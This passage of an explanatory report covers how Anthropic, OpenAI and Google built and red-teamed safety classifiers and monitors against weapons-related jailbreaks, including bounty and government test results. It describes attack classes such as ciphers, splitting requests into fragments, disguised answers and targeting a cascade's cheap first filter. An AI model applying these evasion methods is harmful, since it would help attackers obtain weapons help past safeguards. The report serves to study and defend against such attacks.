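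The evidence for the practical version in the paper by Sharma and colleagues came from automated tests. In the main one, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts got past the classifiers. That test used about 10,000 artificial prompts, and the researchers had removed any that failed even on a helpful-only model, which helps explain why the model without classifiers did so badly. On a sample of prompts from the private bounty, an ordinary Claude model without classifiers gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 14% of the time. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

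The improved method did even better than the prototype on the bounty prompts. The researchers caution that the comparison may not be fully representative, because the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

They also checked whether the output classifier stopped harmful answers soon enough. In 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, it flagged the answer only after the user would have seen harmful information. A test that scores only complete answers would have counted these as successful blocks.

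### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions in order. After two days, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so more people probably tried. Nobody finished in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the approach for some other questions. The other two finished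 without a method general enough to qualify.

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, a bug in the website let some people advance without breaking the filter. The automated marker also refused to mark about 1% of submissions, although Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four people who finished each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, they spent at least three more hours on the last one. The average is only about a working week for a skilled person, but it is a far greater barrier than the 45 automated attempts that often sufficed against general-purpose moderation filters in tests by Yeo and colleagues.

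The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the marker whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might learn this only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker could take longer than a week.

The successful answers usually contained less detail than those from a helpful-only model. On the sixth question, they averaged 6.0, compared with 9.6 for the helpful-only model, but on the second they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so their scores don't show how much information the jailbreaks could have produced.

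### The standard that Claude Opus 4 had to meet

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the requirements apply to a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the standard as a precaution. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the lower ASL-2 standard.

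Part of ASL-3 concerns protecting the model from theft. The part that applies to filters requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and it sets seven criteria. Anthropic must:

- identify the likely threats
- build several layers of defence
- have red-teamers test them with realistic access
- fix breaches quickly
- decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable
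- set rules for trusted users who get looser filters
- meet the same criteria when another company hosts the model

None of the criteria sets a maximum leakage rate, and the red-teaming criterion doesn't specify a number of hours or a pass mark. Anthropic says it lacks solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk of AI-assisted weapons, so it interprets the standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly. Because Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, its conclusion that it met the standard is only as convincing as the tests behind it.

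Anthropic was concerned about a person without specialist training who asks the model dozens of questions while working on a weapon for weeks or months. It worried most that such a person would use a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online. Before these classifiers, such jailbreaks were widely available and worked on most AI models.

### The layers around the classifier

The classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. The public challenge had tested the method on chemical weapons, which the deployed classifiers didn't yet cover. The output classifier still evaluated answers without the requests that prompted them, and Cunningham and colleagues later found that attackers could exploit this.

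Other safeguards were meant to catch what the classifiers missed. Opus 4 had its own refusal training, and slower, more accurate classifiers searched past traffic for successful jailbreaks. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the unreleased filters, which were then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program moved to Opus 4 on the day of its release. The bounty and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it had a fix for each.

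Anthropic expected to make many repairs within one to ten days. To test this, it split about 16,000 prompts from the private bounty into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a new classifier on those variations. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of hard biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Because the later attacks had also been written against the old classifier, the experiment shows that the new one recognised similar attacks, but not how long it would keep working once people began attacking it.

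Anthropic exempted certain organisations from some of the blocking because some legitimate research needs answers that the classifiers block. These organisations needed an existing relationship with the company, a record of following its rules and basic security measures. Anthropic checked that they were legitimate, continued to monitor their use and could switch the filters back on. However, someone who stole an exempt organisation's access key could get round the classifiers without a jailbreak.

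### How much Anthropic expected to get through

In tests before the release, the new filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that used known jailbreak techniques on 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of prompts that had drawn harmful answers in the earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. These are good results, but they don't show how well the filters would block new kinds of attack. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust than the human tests implied, because it used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms.

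| Version | Weapons covered | Refusals | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% of traffic | About 4,700 hours of human testing, no universal jailbreak |
| Practical version | Chemical | 0.38 points more than without filters | Automated prompts, 4.4% succeeded |
| Public challenge | Chemical | Higher target than for deployment | About 3,700 hours of human testing, one universal jailbreak |
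| Claude Opus 4 | Biological at first | Lower target than in the challenge | Automated prompts and a bounty before release, a few potentially effective jailbreaks |

Anthropic also estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most three to six days a month. This was a judgment based on test results and how quickly it expected to repair its defences. Anthropic considered this acceptable partly because someone who needed steady advice for weeks would keep losing access. But someone who could save up questions and ask them all while a jailbreak was available would be hindered much less. The company acknowledged that it couldn't be confident how much help a novice could get in a short time.

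It also argued that jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse, and tested this with one jailbreak and 24 people who had scientific or technical training but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had the guarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak automatically. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only internet search. But with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would weaken the model as much.

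Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the measures aren't meant to address other kinds of misuse, stop non-universal jailbreaks, or withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against anyone who needed only a little help or who took a route to a weapon that it hadn't studied. It thought such cases less likely but said it was uncertain about this.

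## July to December 2025: other providers' filters and the first government tests

OpenAI faced a similar decision when it launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. ChatGPT agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards its policy requires for models that can. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a public account of its testing, gives results for several of these safeguards. Google's AI laboratory later published a study of filters for its Gemini model. Meanwhile, government testers in Britain and the United States spent months looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

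### OpenAI's two-step monitor

OpenAI's system first runs a fast classifier that checks whether a text relates to biology. If it does, the system sends the text to a monitor, which is a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). The monitor compares the text with a written policy to determine whether the user may see it.

The policy divides biology into three levels. The most serious level covers weapons help with almost no legitimate use. The second, high-risk dual use, covers practical help with designing, modifying, growing or spreading an agent that can reproduce itself. Much vaccine research falls into this level. The lowest level covers general scientific explanations. The monitor is meant to separate the top two levels from everything else.

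OpenAI's system checks users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Checking tool calls matters because an agent can assist a harmful project by running software, even if its final answer looks innocent. OpenAI acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible working before the system blocks the final answer, but thought this information was unlikely to be detailed enough to be dangerous.

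Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. It saves money because most conversations have nothing to do with biology, so the expensive monitor runs on only a small part of the traffic. But if the first classifier wrongly treats a text as unrelated to biology, the monitor never checks it.

### What the recall figures measure

OpenAI tested the two parts separately, on different kinds of text.

| Part | What it had to find | Test set | Recall | Precision |
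|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology content | Text resembling ordinary traffic, with artificial labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help or high-risk dual use | Deliberately hard examples, labelled by biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, so its recall largely reflects that choice. About a quarter of the content it passed to the monitor was unrelated to biology. These false positives waste computing power, but they don't block anyone unless the monitor also makes a mistake.

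The monitor missed about 16% of the content it should have caught. Its test set included borderline cases and successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor would probably catch more than 84% of plainly harmful answers. It could catch far fewer if an attacker designed the answers to get past this version.

The 16% is also different from the share of harmful requests that succeed, because the main model must write a harmful answer before the monitor can miss it. In a separate test without the monitor, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts from biology experts. Multiplying the remaining 12% by the monitor's 16% would suggest that about 2% of such prompts succeed. That calculation assumes, without support from OpenAI's figures, that the monitor does equally well on both test sets and that prompts which get past the model are no more likely than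 others to get past the monitor.

If the monitor's two steps missed examples independently, together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of the hard examples. But an attacker who disguises biology as another topic is trying to fool the topic classifier, and OpenAI measured that classifier on ordinary text. Its recall on disguised text could be well below 96%.

Recall also measures only how well a monitor enforces the policy. OpenAI notes that experts disagree about some dual-use research, so the policy itself could allow high-risk information to leak. The test wouldn't count this as a miss, because the monitor would have applied the policy correctly.

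In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 repeated all these figures. The company was using the same monitor models and had not retested them. That is partly reasonable, since a monitor reads text whichever model wrote it. But a new model may write answers unlike those in the old test set, and the old figures don't show whether the monitor handles those answers equally well.

### When people attacked OpenAI's system

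OpenAI recruited 16 experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to test ChatGPT agent. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, and 16 of these exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases fell into each group, so there could have been up to 16 real failures.

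The GPT-5 tests were larger. Nineteen people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours attacking the model through its developer interface. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, roughly one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and says the monitor would have blocked all three. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, which specialises in such tests, participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 good jailbreaks, just under 1%. OpenAI checked 60 examples. The monitor would have blocked 58 of them, and the other two had been wrongly marked as harmful.

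The monitor missed nothing harmful in those 60 examples, whereas it missed 16% on OpenAI's own hard test. One likely explanation is that the contest participants weren't trying to fool it. OpenAI's phrase "would have been blocked" suggests that it ran the monitor on answers participants had already obtained. If so, they had little reason to disguise those answers.

Testers who did attack the monitor had more success. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 80 hours on GPT-5 and found a possible way past the monitor, but the method made the answers much worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still fixing this flaw when it published the system card. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off enough warnings to lose their account.

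OpenAI also considered whether someone could collect dangerous information in small, harmless-looking pieces. It called this risk low, based on a trial of ChatGPT agent. People with scientific or technical training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about producing biological agents, one using the agent with its safeguards on and one without any AI model. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with and 37.8% without.

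The trial is weak support for that conclusion. OpenAI designed it to detect only a large effect, and the statistical test was whether the benefit exceeded a large benchmark, so the results are consistent with a moderate benefit. Each quiz also lasted an hour, while OpenAI's account of the threat describes someone who uses the model for weeks or months.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind looked for a filter that needs less computation. As a language model processes a request, it converts each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to compute its answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model has to calculate them anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe needs less than one ten-thousandth of the computation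 of a separate language model.

Researchers studied cybersecurity requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. The study covered only what users send to the model, and the researchers left probes on the model's answers to future work. The results therefore show how well Google can detect dangerous requests, but they provide little information about harmful answers to requests that look innocent.

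The simplest version, a linear probe, gives a request of n tokens the score

(1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is a list of weights that the probe learned in training. Averaging works badly for long requests because a few harmful sentences hardly change the average. When the researchers placed attacks among very long passages of computer code, this probe missed 99% of them. They also tried designs that use the highest score from single tokens. One of these caught every attack in the long code, but it flagged 44% of harmless long requests. The design they chose takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless requests.

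The researchers compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they instructed to act as a filter.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long code missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten to hide them, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
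| Harmless short security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The researchers ranked the filters by a single error score that combined all their tests. The probe scored 2.6% and Flash scored 2.0%. In this score, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but it means a filter with a 2.6% error score can miss more than 40% of disguised attacks.

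Using the probe and Flash together gave a lower error score than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. Google's first step differs from OpenAI's, which passes on everything that appears to concern biology. In Google's cascade, a dangerous request skips the second check if the probe scores it as clearly harmless, even if the probe recognises the topic. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

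### Comparing what the companies published

| Provider and model | Layers described | Subjects | Published error rates | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Refusal training, topic classifier, reasoning monitor, account bans | Biology | Monitor missed 16% of hard examples | AISI, its US counterpart, FAR.AI, Gray Swan and others |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Refusal training, input and output classifiers, later review of traffic | Biological weapons at first | Filters missed 0.3% of prompts with known jailbreak techniques and 1.7% of attacks that had worked in a bounty | AISI, its US counterpart, bounty participants |
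| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probes on requests, plus a language model for uncertain cases in tests | Cybersecurity | Chosen probe missed 2% to 42% of attacks, depending on the test | Google's researchers, using automated attacks |

These error rates can't be used to rank the providers. Anthropic's 0.3% comes from tests of known techniques, while OpenAI's 16% comes from examples that OpenAI chose because they were hard. The order might have changed if the companies had swapped test sets. Google published the most detailed breakdown by type of attack and also the highest miss rate, which may reflect its willingness to publish bad results more than the quality of its filters.

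The filters also cover different subjects. Anthropic, for example, built a separate classifier for nuclear topics with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic says early data suggested that the classifier worked well on real Claude conversations, but this is hard to assess without error rates.

### What the government testers could see

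AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had far more access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its biology safeguards that AISI began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI prototype filters, models with some safeguards removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI also switched off account bans and selected safeguards so the testers could attack one part at a time. The two teams met about once a week. AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked it again.

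Over four rounds, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven. By the time GPT-5 came out, AISI had produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others covered problems in the surrounding product, including ways for harmful content to enter or leave without any filter checking it. A more accurate classifier would not have fixed those gaps or the similar wiring fault in Anthropic's private bounty.

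CAISI's best-known finding was a pair of security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but that is little evidence of how quickly it can repair a biology filter, where a fix may require new training data and can increase false alarms.

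Both bodies also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, and found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success.

| Weakness | Anthropic's response by September 2025 |
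|---|---|
| Hidden instructions or false notes that misled the classifier | Patched |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection |
| Harmful text split into harmless-looking pieces | Improved the filters |
| An automated system that turned a weak attack into a universal jailbreak | Using the result to improve the safeguards |

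Glukhov and colleagues predicted on theoretical grounds in 2023 that encoding harmful content or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces would defeat filters. The tests confirmed that such attacks worked against a commercial system. Anthropic's decision to rebuild part of its defences suggests that it didn't think more training examples would solve the problem.

According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the company's safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. But neither company's post gives the hours AISI and CAISI spent or the share of attacks that still succeeded after the repairs.

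Almost all public information about these flaws comes from the affected companies. In its short statement *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI confirms that it had access to private tools and details of the safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, does the same. The arrangement was also voluntary, so a company could later choose to share less. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand.

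### Forty times more effort

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing across more than 30 AI systems. It compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first model. The second model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

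The figure compares only two models, which AISI doesn't name, so some of the difference could come from which companies made them. Davies, who works on AISI's jailbreak tests, says the latest models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. With a tenfold gap between companies at one time, comparing two models can't show how fast the whole industry improved.

An attacker also has to spend the seven hours only once. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. This weakens an argument Anthropic made for Opus 4, that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse. Anthropic had tested one jailbreak with a small group of people, while AISI's finding covers many systems. However, AISI measured how accurate the answers were and Anthropic measured how well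 people could plan with them, so both results could be right.

Progress was much smaller outside biology. The model Davies described took five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests, which was no longer than the weaker model in the fortyfold comparison had taken for biological misuse. One reason is that companies focused on a few subjects. AISI suggests that biological misuse may also be easier to filter than subjects where harmful and ordinary requests look more alike. Even within one subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

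### Investment or intelligence

UK AISI's report supports Davies's view that the gains come mainly from companies' investment in defences, not from more capable models. AISI measured each model's resistance to attacks from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan, and compared this with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

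That is good evidence that capability alone doesn't make models safe, but weaker evidence that investment does, because AISI didn't measure spending. The case for investment relies on what AISI saw while working with the companies and on timing, as the improvements followed new training methods, monitors and repair programmes. AISI's explanation also fits the difference in one model's results between subjects. The model was equally capable in both tests, but its maker had concentrated its defences on biology.

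Greater capability can even help the attacker, because a powerful model may understand a language or code that the smaller model monitoring it doesn't. This is a practical version of the weakness Ball and colleagues described with puzzles. A company that upgrades its main model may therefore have to upgrade its filters to keep the same level of protection.

Filters offer little protection when users can download the model. Meta's Llama Guard, for instance, works only if the person running the model switches it on. AISI found that people can cheaply remove the refusal training from such models, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Early research suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data could help, but AISI says it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

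AISI therefore sees strong filters on the leading models mainly as a way to give governments and companies time to prepare other defences. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall, so others will eventually offer the same ability with weaker protection. AISI cites outside estimates that in 2025 the best freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If dangerous abilities spread at that pace, even an unbreakable filter would delay wide access by less than a year.

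## January 2026: judging the answer in context, at lower cost

By the end of 2025, Anthropic knew of several ways around the filters it had released with Claude Opus 4, and the filters were expensive to run. In January 2026 it published a redesign. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, tests four systems in turn and ends with one that needs about 3.5% of the computing power of the 2025 design. The evidence for the savings is strong, but the gain in security is harder to judge because the researchers changed several other things between tests.

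### Two ways past the 2025 filters

In the 2025 design, the input classifier read only the request and the output classifier only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that exploited this.

Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into fragments scattered through a long, mostly harmless text, so the input classifier detects nothing harmful in any one passage. The model then reassembles the request and answers it. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to word its answer so that it looks harmless. Some of these disguises, such as standard computer encodings, are recognisable without the request, but others make sense only to someone who has read it, so an output classifier that sees only the answer is unlikely to catch them.

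Following such instructions makes a model worse at its task. The researchers tested two attacks that combined fragments with a disguised answer, using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about a seventh of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

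The drop to 32.3% supports Anthropic's earlier argument that jailbreaks tend to degrade the answers they produce. But attackers can choose the jailbreak that degrades them least, so the 49% is the more worrying result. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve even more of the model's ability, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already reported universal jailbreaks with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the request, so the figures don't show how much that kind of disguise lowers accuracy.

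### Reading the request and the answer together

The remedy was an exchange classifier, a filter that judges the answer together with the request. It first scores the request alone, as an input classifier does. As the main model writes, the exchange classifier scores each new batch of tokens along with everything before it. The system stores its calculations for the request and reuses them for each batch, a technique called prompt caching, because repeating them would be slow.

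Judging the answer in context helps against both classes of attack. Fragments are hard to spot in a long text, but the model often reassembles them at the start of its answer. The result tends to look like the ciphers that Anthropic already trains its filters to block. A disguised answer is also easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise. The method doesn't help against someone who collects harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations.

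The researchers gave their input classifier the answer as well as the input, so they didn't need to train a new kind of filter. The classifier's design had already proved the more accurate at judging answers.

To compare the old and new designs, Anthropic set both to refuse 0.1% of the same public conversations and paid people to attack them. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight. The pass mark for each answer was a half score, as in the 2025 bounty.

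Testers found 13 serious breaches of the 2025 design in 695,000 queries and 2 breaches of the exchange classifier in 226,000. The rate fell by slightly more than half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. Four breaches of the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took 27 hours to find on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight, after 100 hours of work.

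The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old design and Claude Opus 4 in the new one. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because the 2025 experiments had shown that resistance to attack depended mainly on the classifiers. That seems reasonable, though a more capable model may be better at following requests disguised in complicated ways. If so, the exchange classifier's task was harder, and it helped more than the comparison shows.

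It also cost about 50% more to run, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now checked both the requests and the answers. The old design had used a small model to check the answers.

### Letting a cheap filter go first

To bring the cost down, Anthropic built a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in an earlier Anthropic study called *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost of such a system as

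C = C₁ + f·C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running the cheap and expensive classifiers on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that goes on to the expensive one. In the cascade that Anthropic tested in 2026, f was about 10%. If C₂ is 1, the total is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The cascade therefore uses less than half the computing power needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything, and the first-stage classifier accounts for about 77% of what it uses. The new system needed 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from Anthropic's move to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and from more efficient software, which together cut the second-stage classifier's computing needs to a third. The cascade reduced computing needs by a further factor of roughly two.

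In a cascade, the first classifier uses little compute and sends any exchange it flags to a second classifier that uses more. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 10,000 reach the second classifier and the system refuses 36. In the rest of the flagged exchanges, users notice at most a short delay. Blocking 10% of traffic would make a chatbot unusable, but because a flag leads only to another check, engineers can set the first classifier's threshold very low. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's own red-teaming data.

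As in OpenAI's system, a harmful exchange that the lightweight first classifier misses never reaches the stronger second one. If, for example, the first flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%, and improving the second classifier cannot raise that above 98%. An attacker can also concentrate on getting past the weaker first classifier. In their earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that on a fixed set of prompts, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, because the first classifier removed harmless prompts that the strongest would have flagged. They doubted that this advantage would survive attackers who deliberately looked for ways past the first classifier.

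Anthropic's first-stage classifier looks for signs of an attack, whereas OpenAI's looked for a topic and Google's forwarded the cases it was unsure about. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) argues that uncertainty is an imperfect guide to when to use the second-stage classifier, which needs more compute. Some of the extra checks waste computation, and replacing the first classifier's score with the second's can make the result less safe.

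In the bounty, testers found five serious breaches of Anthropic's cascade in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand. The exchange classifier's rate was almost exactly the same, but the cascade used less than a fifth as much computation.

### A filter built on the model's own activations

Since the cheap classifier now accounted for most of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. Unlike the probes in Google's study, it follows the model's answer as well as the user's request. At each token t it computes

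zₜ = w·xₜ + b,

where xₜ is the list of the model's activations at that token, and w and b are numbers learned in training. Another formula turns the score into a probability of harm:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of 3 to about 95% and a score of −4 to about 2%. The researchers illustrate the compute required with Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose design is public. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

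In this simple form the probe works poorly on a live answer, for two reasons. The first is that a single score above the threshold ends the answer, so each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If a stray high score occurred at one token in 100,000, about 1% of harmless answers with 1,000 tokens would contain one. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over the latest M tokens:

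z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, where m = M.

They found that a window of M = 16 tokens worked best. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −4, the average is −3.25, so the single high score has little effect. A harmful passage usually produces many high scores in a row, which raise the average. If the window is too long, the probe becomes less accurate again.

In live use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average so that older tokens gradually count for less. It then has to store only one number instead of sixteen.

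The other difficulty is that each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph before only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat that opening as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it a probability of harm near 50%. On a live service, many ordinary openings would then get suspicious scores.

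Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving some tokens more weight in training than others. The probe's total penalty for an exchange is

L = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with aₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ).

Here y is the label, ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and the sum over s covers every position that the probe scores. The weights aₜ are calculated with a softmax, so they add up to 1, and most of the weight goes to the positions with the highest scores. The setting τ controls how concentrated the weight is on those positions, and the researchers used τ = 1.

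The table shows the penalty with equal weights and with softmax weights for an example exchange with three positions, which the probe scores −4, −4 and 3.

| True label | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to give the opening a low score and the later passage a high one. Equal weights would still produce a large penalty for the opening, but softmax weights produce very little. If the exchange is harmless, the high score was a false alarm that would have cut off the answer, and softmax weights triple the penalty for it. Softmax weights suit a live filter because the filter's decision depends on the highest score.

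Sharma and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by gradually shifting training to the highest score alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, combining softmax weighting with smoothing let fewer attacks through than that method, softmax weighting alone, or smoothing alone.

### How good the probe is

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, excluding anyone whose attacks were in the training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it used activations from every layer of the model. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the one made from Haiku 4.5.

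This result probably overstates the probe's performance somewhat. The testers had written their attacks against other filters, so they had no reason to disguise anything from a probe. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, even if the user would already have read something harmful by then. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

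Anthropic's public summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026), argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal activations. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Kramár and colleagues reported that their probes for Gemini did little to stop attackers who adapt. The bounty on Anthropic's complete system is better evidence than either argument, since attackers faced a working probe. They also faced a second classifier, though, so the result doesn't show how the probe would do alone.

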